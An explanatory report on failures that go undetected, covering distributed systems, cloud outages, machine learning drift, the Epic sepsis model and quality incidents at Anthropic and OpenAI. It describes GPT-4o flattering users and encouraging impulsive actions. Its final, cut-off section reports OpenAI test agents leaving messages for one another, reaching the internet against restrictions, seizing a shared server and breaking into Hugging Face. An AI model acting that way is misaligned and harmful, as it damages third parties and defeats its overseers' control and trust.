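### When the user sees no error either

All these methods need some sign of trouble, such as an error, a timeout or a crash. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) studies failures that give no such sign, in which a system answers normally but breaks a promise about what it does. For example, ZooKeeper promises to delete certain files when a program's connection ends. In one production failure, a program that read messages from Kafka crashed but its file remained, and Kafka's clients kept trying to contact the dead program. HDFS relies on the same promise when it elects a new master to replace a failed one.

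Lou and colleagues randomly sampled bug reports from nine widely used systems and found that such violations made up 39% of the production failures, averaged over the systems. The share ranged from 20% for the database MongoDB to 57% for the search engine Elasticsearch. Across all the reports, it was 36% (268 of 747). The 2020 study of partial failures classed only 15% as silent, but it sampled only critical bugs and excluded complete crashes, so its figure is not directly comparable.

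A detailed look at 109 of the violations gave these results:

- 87% broke a promise that the system's documentation or settings stated explicitly.
- 68% broke a promise that dated from the system's first stable release.
- 73% concerned a promise that at least one existing test covered.
- 74% could be recognised from information within a single component.
- In 40%, the system kept its promise at first and broke it later.

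The last result means that a check at the end of an operation often comes too early. HDFS, for example, once correctly placed the copies of a data block on different racks, but after some machines failed, all the copies ended up on one rack. The tests missed such failures because they usually reproduced one bug under one set of conditions.

In 34 cases, the bug report described how users had noticed the problem. In about a third of these, an unrelated request produced a harmless error. In the rest, someone noticed something odd in a log, a file or the speed of another task. These are only the violations that someone found, and others may have gone unnoticed.

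One defence is to make the violation visible. MongoDB's developers left many internal consistency checks on in the version that customers run, so a failed check crashes the program, and ordinary observers detect a failure that would otherwise be silent. MongoDB had the lowest share of silent violations, though the study cannot prove that the checks are the reason, and some users suffered crashes after upgrading.

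Lou and colleagues also built Oathkeeper, which learns the rules from past bugs. Developers usually add a test when they fix a bug. Oathkeeper runs that test on the faulty and repaired versions, derives a general rule by comparing the results, and checks that rule in production. Using rules from older bugs, it detected six of seven violations that developers introduced 9 to 34 months later, and it reduced throughput by 1.27% on average.

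*Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (2025) describes T2C, which converts a system's existing tests into checks that run in production. On four large systems, T2C's checks detected 15 of 20 reproduced silent failures. Both tools can check a promise only if developers have written a test for it. In the 2022 study, 27% of the violations involved a promise that no test covered at the time.

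## How long do real outages go unnoticed or misdiagnosed?

Researchers mostly tested these detectors on faults they already knew about. Records of real outages show how long unexpected faults last, but these records usually come from the company that had the outage.

### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Operators divide an incident into stages, and *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that diagnose cloud incidents, lists four. In detection, a monitor or a customer reports that something is wrong. In triage, engineers judge how serious it is and assign it to a team. In diagnosis, the team looks for the cause, and in mitigation it restores the service. Mitigation doesn't have to remove the cause. Engineers can end an outage by undoing a faulty update, then fix the bug weeks later.

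In Gray's formula for availability, MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR), the mean time to repair covers all four stages. Suppose that a service has a fault every 1,000 hours, and that engineers need 0.2 hours to diagnose and repair it once they know about it. If detection takes 0.1 hours, availability is

1,000 / (1,000 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 99.97%,

which means about 2.6 hours of downtime a year. If detection takes 5 hours, availability falls to 99.48%, or about 45 hours of downtime a year. Engineers who halved their repair time in the second case would raise availability only to 99.49%. If they halved the detection time instead, it would rise to 99.73%.

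The formula treats a service as either up or down, which can hide a gray failure. If the fault that takes 5 hours to detect affects only 2% of users, the average user loses about 0.1 hours, and the service's overall availability is still 99.99%. That looks better than a fault that affects everyone for 0.3 hours, but if the same 2% are affected each time, their availability is 99.48%.

### What public reports show

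In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues studied outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's EC2. They searched the web for each service and each month from 2009 to 2015, read the first 30 results, and collected 1,247 news articles and provider reports on 597 unplanned outages.

Of all the outages, 69% had a reported duration but only 242 (41%) had a reported cause. The median duration ranged from 1.5 to 24 hours, depending on the cause. Outages caused by natural disasters and power failures tended to last longest because these events often disabled the backups too. In an average year, 25 of the 32 services fell short of 99.9% availability, which allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year. The true downtime must be higher, since some outages never became public and others had no published duration.

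Gunawi and colleagues did not split these durations into stages or record who noticed each outage first, so their study can't show how many outages customers found. It is more useful on why spare parts did not help. Recovery depends on a chain of three steps, and they found outages in which each step had failed:

- **The system has to detect the fault.** Amazon's S3 monitored surges in requests to read and write data but not in requests to check users' identity, and a surge of the latter caused an outage in 2008.
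- **The switch to the spare has to work.** In other outages, backup generators did not start or a network did not move to its backup switch.
- **The spare has to work.** In one case, the main and backup network devices had the same memory fault.

Some services also went down again just after they had recovered, because millions of users reconnected at once.

### What Microsoft's monitors missed

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) uses Microsoft's internal records to study 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting service. According to Satarin's (2023) slides summarising the paper, detection worked as it should in 52% of the incidents, and the records were unclear in another 12%. The remaining 36% had detection problems, most often a bug in a monitor (10.5%), a missing monitor (8.6%) or missing measurements (8.6%).

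Code bugs and failures in other services that Teams depends on took longest to detect, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend more testing of code changes and more monitoring across related services. Some of the supporting figures rest on few cases. They attribute 70% of the incidents without a monitor to code bugs, which is about nine of 13, and 42% of the incidents that monitoring could not have detected to dependencies, which is about three of seven.

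In 30% of the incidents, repair was slow even after engineers had found the cause, because of poor documentation, slow deployment or manual steps. Undoing a recent change was much faster than writing a fix. Code or configuration bugs caused 40% of the incidents, but nearly 80% of all the incidents ended without a code or configuration fix.

*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 300 Microsoft services over one year. Monitors detected 96.7% of incidents. Customers and engineers found most of the other 3.3%, and the source of some is unknown. On average, incidents reported by customers took 10.7 times as long to detect as those found by monitors, and incidents reported by engineers took about ten times as long. These averages exclude the fastest and slowest 5% of cases. One in ten customer-reported incidents took more than 46 times the monitor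 average to detect. If all of the 3.3% took ten times as long to detect as those found by monitors, they would account for a quarter of the total time that incidents went undetected.

Customer-reported incidents also took 3.75 times as long to mitigate, though late detection may not be the main reason. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found the same pattern and attributed it partly to the troubleshooting guides that automatic alerts often link to. According to Ganatra and colleagues, teams mostly add monitors after an incident, so the monitors cover problems the team has met before. That leaves customers to find the unfamiliar ones, which would probably take longer to fix even if a monitor had caught them.

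The 96.7% also depends on what counts as an incident. Monitors open many incidents that nobody investigates, and at some services these make up a large share of the total. In contrast, *State of Production Reliability Report* (Srivastava, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 professionals, says that customers discover almost 40% of incidents before engineers do. The survey comes from NeuBird, which has a commercial interest in the problem, and it relies on what staff remember or estimate. Neither figure is a good general estimate, but Microsoft's at least comes from records of individual incidents.

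### Why the alarm did not sound

Ganatra and colleagues then studied incidents that monitors had missed. They counted an incident as missed if no monitor caught its early symptoms and a person or another monitor reported it only after it had done significant harm. This is close to the 2017 definition of gray failure. They examined 579 improvements that teams had made to their monitoring after serious incidents. People labelled about 200 of these and checked the labels that a language model proposed for the rest.

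| What was wrong with the monitoring | Share of improvements | Share of these incidents that became outages |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements existed, but no monitor used them for this situation | 40% | 26% |
| Measurements were missing or unsuitable | 18% | 20% |
| The rule for raising an alarm was wrong | 13% | 41% |
| A monitor existed but did not cover the case | 10% | 35% |
| The monitor had a configuration bug | 6% | 27% |
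| Other problems, mainly missing instructions for staff | 6% | 43% |

The remaining 6% did not concern monitoring. Missing measurements explain fewer than one in five of the improvements. In more than half, the team had the data but had no alarm for the situation, or had an alarm with the wrong rule. This supports the practitioner's objection to the 2017 paper that operators already have enough measurements but lack a way to interpret them.

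The last row shows a failure after detection. Often a monitor had raised a minor alert before the outage, but the engineer on duty had no guide explaining it and took no action. A better observer would not have helped in these cases.

Teams also repeat one another's mistakes. In one incident, a service could not connect to its database and had no alarm for failed connections, so the team added one. Later, a second service, which shared more than 40% of the first one's dependencies, had database timeouts, and again no monitor detected them. An employee noticed the problem by chance or during a routine inspection.

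The study covers only improvements that teams had finished and documented, so it leaves out faults that teams could not find a way to monitor. These may include many intrinsic gray failures, in which no single component has enough information to detect the fault.

### Two hours with the wrong suspect

Once staff know about a problem, diagnosis can take most of the time needed to resolve it. Between 2024 and October 2025, engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, took about 52 minutes on average to locate the cause of a failure. *KRCA* (2026) reports that the average fell to 11.8 minutes in the following months, after the company introduced an AI diagnosis tool. The two periods contain different failures, so the tool may not explain the whole improvement. The tool named the right service and type of failure in 82% of 483 emergencies and was wrong or incomplete in about 87.

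Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 shows how a reasonable suspicion can delay diagnosis. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline on the same day:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change access permissions in a database |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | Engineers investigate Workers KV, a storage service with many errors |
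| 13:05 | A bypass around the failing program reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that a configuration file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from producing new versions of the file |
| 14:30 | Most services work again |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

The file listed the features, or traits of a request, that a machine learning model uses to estimate whether a website visitor is a person or a program. A database query produced this list, and after the permissions changed, the query returned many entries more than once. The file normally held about 60 features. It now exceeded a limit of 200, and the program that handles customers' traffic crashed when it loaded the file.

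The database cluster was receiving the change gradually, and the system produced a new file every five minutes. If the query ran on a part of the cluster that already had the change, the new file was bad. Otherwise it was good, and the whole network recovered for a while. Internal faults at Cloudflare rarely come and go like this, so engineers suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic. Cloudflare had faced several such attacks shortly before. Its status page, which is hosted entirely outside Cloudflare's network, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both.

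By Cloudflare's timeline, detection took three minutes, diagnosis about two hours, and repair 53 minutes. The last services recovered 2 hours and 36 minutes later. The boundaries between these stages are inexact. Cloudflare puts the start of the failures at 11:20 elsewhere in its account, and it also lists the identification of the faulty module under 14:24, which would make the diagnosis almost three hours long.

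*Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, notes that the errors indicated a failure inside the servers rather than a broken connection. This was evidence for an internal fault, but it didn't rule out an attack, since a flood of requests can also make servers fail.

A monitor that counted errors would also have recorded part of the network as healthy during the outage. Some customers still used an older version of Cloudflare's program, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked automated traffic blocked real people.

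Misleading first symptoms are not unusual. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026) describes an outage in which virtual machines could not move between hosts after an upgrade of the software that runs them. The cause was an older defect that had stopped the system from saving configuration changes to disk, so a reboot brought back outdated settings. The paper presents LOGOS, a tool that organises floods of alerts by the order in which they arise, and reports that the fault could have been isolated hours before the outage from the alerts available by then. But the researchers had a language model attempt a diagnosis after each new alert, then picked the earliest point at which it reached its best result. An operator at the time would not have known which diagnosis was right.

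### What the records leave out

The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, wrote in its *Annual outage analysis* (2019) that providers are sometimes "disarmingly open" in public about outages but more often say little, and that some never admit to an outage. Some in the industry wanted mandatory reporting, as some countries require for security breaches, but the institute thought this unlikely. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a collection of public availability data, notes that cloud services have no equivalent of the agencies that assess the safety of cars.

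Differences in how openly companies report outages also distort comparisons. One social network in Gunawi and colleagues' study had 23 outages a year, far more than most of the others, mainly because the company announced so many of them. News coverage also favours complete outages, which made up 59% of the effects that Gunawi and colleagues recorded, compared with 14% for performance problems. A gray failure that slows service for a few customers will seldom reach the news.

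Internal studies have a similar bias towards severe incidents. Ghosh and colleagues included only severe ones and dropped about 35% of the incidents because the written analysis was incomplete. Severe faults affect many people, so somebody usually notices them quickly. A fault that affects few users may also stay unrepaired for longer. In the study of generative AI services, the least severe incidents took the longest to mitigate because engineers gave them low priority.

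Studies cannot include faults that nobody has found yet, so they can greatly underestimate the average detection time. Suppose half of a company's faults take an hour to detect and the other half take 18 months. A study of the faults that began and ended within one year would include only the first half and would report an average of one hour, when the true average is about nine months. Even when someone finds a fault, the record may put its start at the first complaint because no earlier evidence exists.

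Some choices about which incidents to analyze can make delays look longer than they usually are. Ganatra and colleagues deliberately selected incidents with monitoring problems, and companies may be more likely to write a full analysis of a difficult case. For gray failures, though, the missing cases are mostly the small and undetected ones, so measured detection times probably understate the true delays, by an amount that can't be calculated from these records.

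### One cause or several

Studies also differ in whether they assign an outage one cause or several. Ghosh and colleagues assigned one cause to each incident, so their shares add up to 100%. Gunawi and colleagues allowed several, and gave 340 labels to the 242 outages with a known cause. An Azure outage in 2014 received four because an operator mistakenly applied a configuration change to the entire infrastructure during an upgrade, which exposed a bug in the storage servers. Upgrades account for 16% of the labels, but they contributed to 22% of the outages with a known cause (54 of 242).

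Estimates of human error depend heavily on the definition. It makes up only 4% of Gunawi and colleagues' labels, because they used the label only if a report explicitly blamed a person. If a report mentioned "a configuration problem", they recorded only a configuration fault. Gupta (2025), in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, puts human error at 85% of data-centre outages "by some estimates", without defining the term. A broad definition can produce a high figure from the same events, because somebody could have made a different decision before almost any outage.

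*When Errors Become Narratives* divides the cause of each incident into three parts: a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier that spreads it, and a concealer, the missing check that hides it until a person notices. In Cloudflare's outage, the trigger was the permissions change. The amplifiers were a system that sent each new file to the whole network within minutes and a program that crashed when a file was too large. The outage had no concealer in this sense, because a test detected it within three minutes, although its cause was hidden.

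Naming a single cause makes outages easier for researchers to count and helps engineers decide what to undo during one, whereas a list of contributing causes can always be extended. But the single cause in a report is often the trigger, and the amplifiers remain after engineers remove it. Cloudflare had another global outage on 5 December 2025, which began with a configuration change meant to protect customers from a newly found security flaw. The two triggers had little in common, but Cloudflare started a company-wide programme against "the cause of our last two global outages". The programme included safer ways to introduce configuration changes.

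The claim that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents also depends on how causes are counted. If each incident has one cause, it will usually be a bug, an upgrade or a broken device, and gray failure will rarely be counted. If every contributing cause counts, a monitor that missed the fault is one of them. Ghosh and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the claim under the second method. Detection went wrong in 36% of the severe Teams incidents, and in at most 48% if all the unclear cases are included, which is still less than half. The test is not decisive, because an alarm for the whole service can work properly while a gray failure in one of its components goes unnoticed.

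## How do machine learning models fail without raising an error?

Machine learning models often fail without raising an error because any output in the right format counts as a success. In Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, the wrong bot scores raised no error because they were zero, which is a valid score.

A machine learning model is a program that derives its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of rules a programmer wrote. In production, a server passes each input to the model and returns the result. A health check can confirm that the result arrived in time and in the right format, such as a number between 0 and 1, but a wrong number in that range also passes.

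*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasts machine learning models, which can fail silently, with ordinary software, where a function that receives the wrong type of input usually triggers an error. Even the silent violations in systems such as ZooKeeper usually broke a documented guarantee, but machine learning models are used for tasks where nobody can write down the right output for every photograph or patient.

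### Why the inputs change and the truth comes late

Training-serving skew occurs when the production system computes a model's inputs differently from how the developers computed them for training. Suppose a hospital's model was trained on patients' weights in kilograms, and a new records system sends pounds. The model then treats a 70-kilogram patient as weighing 154 kilograms. Every program runs without an error, but the patient's risk score is wrong.

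In data drift, the inputs change because the world has changed. A model that learned to predict delivery times in cities will probably do worse when the company expands to the countryside, even if the software computes every input correctly.

Operators could detect both problems quickly if they knew the right answers, called labels, but labels are often delayed or missing. A lender may learn only after a year or more whether a borrower repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have.

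A feedback loop arises when a model's output affects the data later used to train or judge it. If an online shop's model puts a product on the front page, the product gets more clicks because of its position. The next version may then be trained as if those clicks showed that customers preferred the product.

### An average that hides a group

Operators who do have labels often track a single accuracy figure, which can hide a serious failure in the same way as the average response time in AWS's example. Suppose that a model is right 96.8% of the time for everybody. Then the data of 5% of users changes, and the model's accuracy for them falls to 60%. Overall accuracy is now

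0.95 × 96.8% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 95%.

An operator with an alarm at 94% would get no warning, although the model fails these users on two requests out of five.

The drop is also hard to tell from chance. If staff check 200 answers, they should expect about six errors before the change and ten after it, a difference that can easily be luck. If they look separately at the ten or so answers that went to the affected group, they should find four errors where they would normally find none. But it is hard to know which groups to separate, because the affected users may have nothing in common except, say, an old version of an app.

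### Comparing distributions

Since labels are scarce, many operators look for changes in the inputs instead. They compare a sample of recent data with a sample from a period when the model worked well. This is hard for images, which have thousands of pixels each, so Rabanser and colleagues tested ways of summarising the data first. The best method overall used the output of the model itself:

1. Run both samples through the model and record the probability that it gives to each possible answer, for example to each of the ten digits.
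2. For each answer, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the old images got a probability below 0.2 for "six" and 75% of the new ones did, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points.
3. Calculate how likely a gap of this size would be if nothing had changed.
4. Raise the alarm if this probability is below 5% divided by the number of answers, which is 0.5% for ten digits. The division limits the false alarms that come from running ten tests at once.

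Rabanser and colleagues tested this method on two standard image collections, to which they added noise, rotations and other changes. It detected 19% of the changes from ten images, 51% from 200 and 79% from 10,000. It detected large changes easily but needed about 10,000 images to detect small ones even half the time. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, the method detected it in 28% of cases with 200 images and in 66% with 10,000. A change that affects only a small group of users is therefore hard to detect this way too.

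### Why an alarm need not mean harm

With a lot of data, statistical tests detect even very small changes. For two samples of n items each, a single Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 19 percentage points for 100 items per sample, but only 0.2 points for a million. A busy service will therefore find a statistically significant change almost every day.

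In one of Rabanser and colleagues' tests, a model trained on photographs of objects taken from one side received photographs taken from the other. This triggered the alarm, but the model was as accurate as before. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which did not harm the model either.

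The reason is that a change in the inputs reduces accuracy only if it sends the model more of the inputs that it gets wrong. If the right answer for each input stays the same, the loss of accuracy is

Q(M) − P(M),

where M is the set of inputs on which the model errs, P(M) their share of the old data and Q(M) their share of the new. A comparison of unlabelled data can show that P and Q differ, but it cannot identify M. And if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, as when a bank redefines a bad loan, such a comparison finds no change at all.

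Rabanser and colleagues suggested labelling a few examples that look least like the old data and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their tests, this required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. The method still requires a person who can label the examples.

More recent work tries to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several attempts, including a second model trained to estimate the errors of the first (Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) and a test that adapts to mild changes in the inputs (Prinster and colleagues, 2025). It criticizes these methods for not setting out what an operator should do after detection. In the terms of the 2017 paper, they provide an observer but no reactor. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution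 Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that should sound only when the model's error rate has risen too far above the rate measured before deployment.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for data in tables, measured how well two tests detect harmful changes in the data. The first test, which looked for any difference in the data, detected 80% of harmful changes on average but also raised an alarm for half of the harmless ones. The second test also required a drop in the model's confidence in its answers. This reduced false alarms from 50% to 17%, while detection fell only to 77%. On one set of hospital data, the first test raised a false alarm every time and the second never did. Because the second test needs both signs, it cannot raise more false alarms than the first, but it will miss a model that becomes less accurate without becoming less confident.

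Engineers may not know what to repair even after a correct alarm. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares the inputs can produce the same shift. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on old data with known labels, then estimates how well the model is performing now and how much a repair would help. Separating the two causes generally improved both estimates, though the researchers simulated the faults.

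### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

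*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first large independent test of Epic's model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

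Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), according to a summary of the study by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, while random alerts for the same share of stays would have caught 18%. An alert would help most when a patient has not received antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 such cases.

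The observers of Epic's sepsis model were the company's own validation and the hospitals' software checks, which showed good accuracy and a steady supply of scores. The users were doctors and nurses, who received many false alerts and no alert for most patients with sepsis. But a nurse could not tell from a single false alert that the model was performing badly, and a missed case produced no alert to complain about. The mismatch became clear only when researchers compared thousands of scores with the patients' outcomes.

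Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about how to define sepsis. A Michigan researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* accepted Epic's analysis as correct given its definition of sepsis, but called that definition, which was based on billing codes, imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because staff had recognised the problem, and a test might count that rise as an early prediction.

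Later studies confirmed that one accuracy figure was not enough. Published AUCs for this first version range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and half of its alerts came at or after the onset of sepsis. There is also some evidence of drift. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news site STAT, which found that the model's predictive value had dropped significantly over time.

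Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in August 2022, using the current international definition of sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the change. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own past patients.

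| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old one's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But most alerts were still false, and a hospital that copied another's alert score could miss many cases. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. With those patients included, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

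This test may contain a feedback loop. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. An alert that merely caused treatment could then look like a correct one in the data. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The definition also excludes patients whose sepsis was not treated, so they never receive a sepsis label. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version.

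### Three bugs at Anthropic

Language models are harder still to check, because many different answers to one question can be acceptable. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the systems that run its Claude models made answers worse for weeks.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
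| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Change undone on 2 September |
| Compiler bug, exposed by new code | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from the options | Code undone on 4 and 12 September |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of the model that could handle very long texts. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic has not published a combined share for all three faults. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

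The same users kept getting bad answers because the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the server that had handled the first one. Suppose that 16% of requests are misrouted and each user sends ten. If the system routed every message independently, about 83% of users would get at least one bad answer, but only 6% would get more than three. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of users would get ten bad answers and the rest would get none. That would explain why some people insisted that the model had become much worse while others noticed no change.

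Anthropic was the observer, and its benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks and trial releases to small groups showed a healthy model. The users were the people and programs sending requests, and a growing number of them found the answers worse. This was a gray failure by the 2017 definition, and it lasted about a month from the first misrouted request to the first routing fix.

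Anthropic gives several reasons for the disagreement. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss it. The scores were also noisy. For example, if a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points from one run to the next. Sending 0.8% of the questions to the wrong servers could lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected answer were wrong. A test that ran only on correctly configured servers would have missed the routing fault. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

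The users' conversations held better evidence, but Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to them, especially when users have not submitted them as feedback. The complaints were confusing because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change.

The compiler bug was close to what Gray called a Heisenbug. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it by accident, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

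### Similar reports since

OpenAI's programming tool Codex drew similar complaints in the autumn of 2025, but the investigation was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the Codex team's own use of the tool nor its main product measurements had shown a problem. The team asked users for more feedback and traced individual complaints to the hardware that had produced the answers. It found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which it removed, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. It did not find a single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Users' complaints are therefore good evidence that something deserves attention, but some of the problems people notice may come from their own longer conversations and more complicated setups, both of which made results worse in the team's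 tests.

In April 2026, Anthropic had to explain a second round of complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in its products, while the underlying service for running the models was unaffected:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code by default spent less effort on reasoning, in order to answer faster.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repeated itself.
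- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told the model to keep its answers very short, which made its programming worse.

The deletion bug was the clearest gray failure. It passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many staff were running versions with unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions, so the tool usually worked for them even though it was faulty for customers who returned to an old session. After the complaints, engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

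The short-answer instruction also passed weeks of internal testing. One of the broader tests Anthropic ran during the investigation showed a drop of 3%, so a better observer could have caught this fault before release. With the first change, however, Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, and the company accepted this in exchange for speed. The observer and the users had roughly the same information but disagreed about whether the result was good enough.

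### When users like the fault

In all these cases, some users could tell that the answers were bad. The GPT-4o update OpenAI released in April 2025 is harder to classify, because many users liked the behaviour that made OpenAI withdraw it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

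Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users with those of people on the old version. Both looked good. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the update because the test results were positive and it had only subjective objections against them.

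The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could expose a very large number of them.

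OpenAI's tests were the observer, and they showed an improvement. Users in the A/B test agreed, so at that stage the update belonged in the same row of the 2017 table as a healthy system. Only the expert testers, who judged the model on OpenAI's behalf, had a different impression. The fault resembles a wrong figure that a customer accepts as right, except that here the customer also gave it a good rating.

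A feedback loop probably contributed. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also relied partly on such ratings, so a model that had learned to earn approval would tend to do well in them, much as replicas running the same faulty program agree on the same wrong answer. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and several other changes in the update may have played a part.

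OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. This gives more weight to the experts, who were the only people to raise a concern before the release, but it will sometimes delay a sound update because an expert's vague unease can be a false alarm.

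## Have AI agents misbehaved while their operators saw nothing wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a bad answer. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of organisations that had never used the agents. In these cases, the operator's monitoring is the observer, and the staff who can stop an agent are the reactor.

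### Ten weeks of signs at OpenAI

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered a break-in between 11 and 13 July 2026. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it had tried to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the dates:

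| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents on a shared software server |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and an OpenAI team notices both the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the messages and to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
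| 4 to 6 July | The agents' traffic brings the server down, and responders find that agents had taken control of it and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
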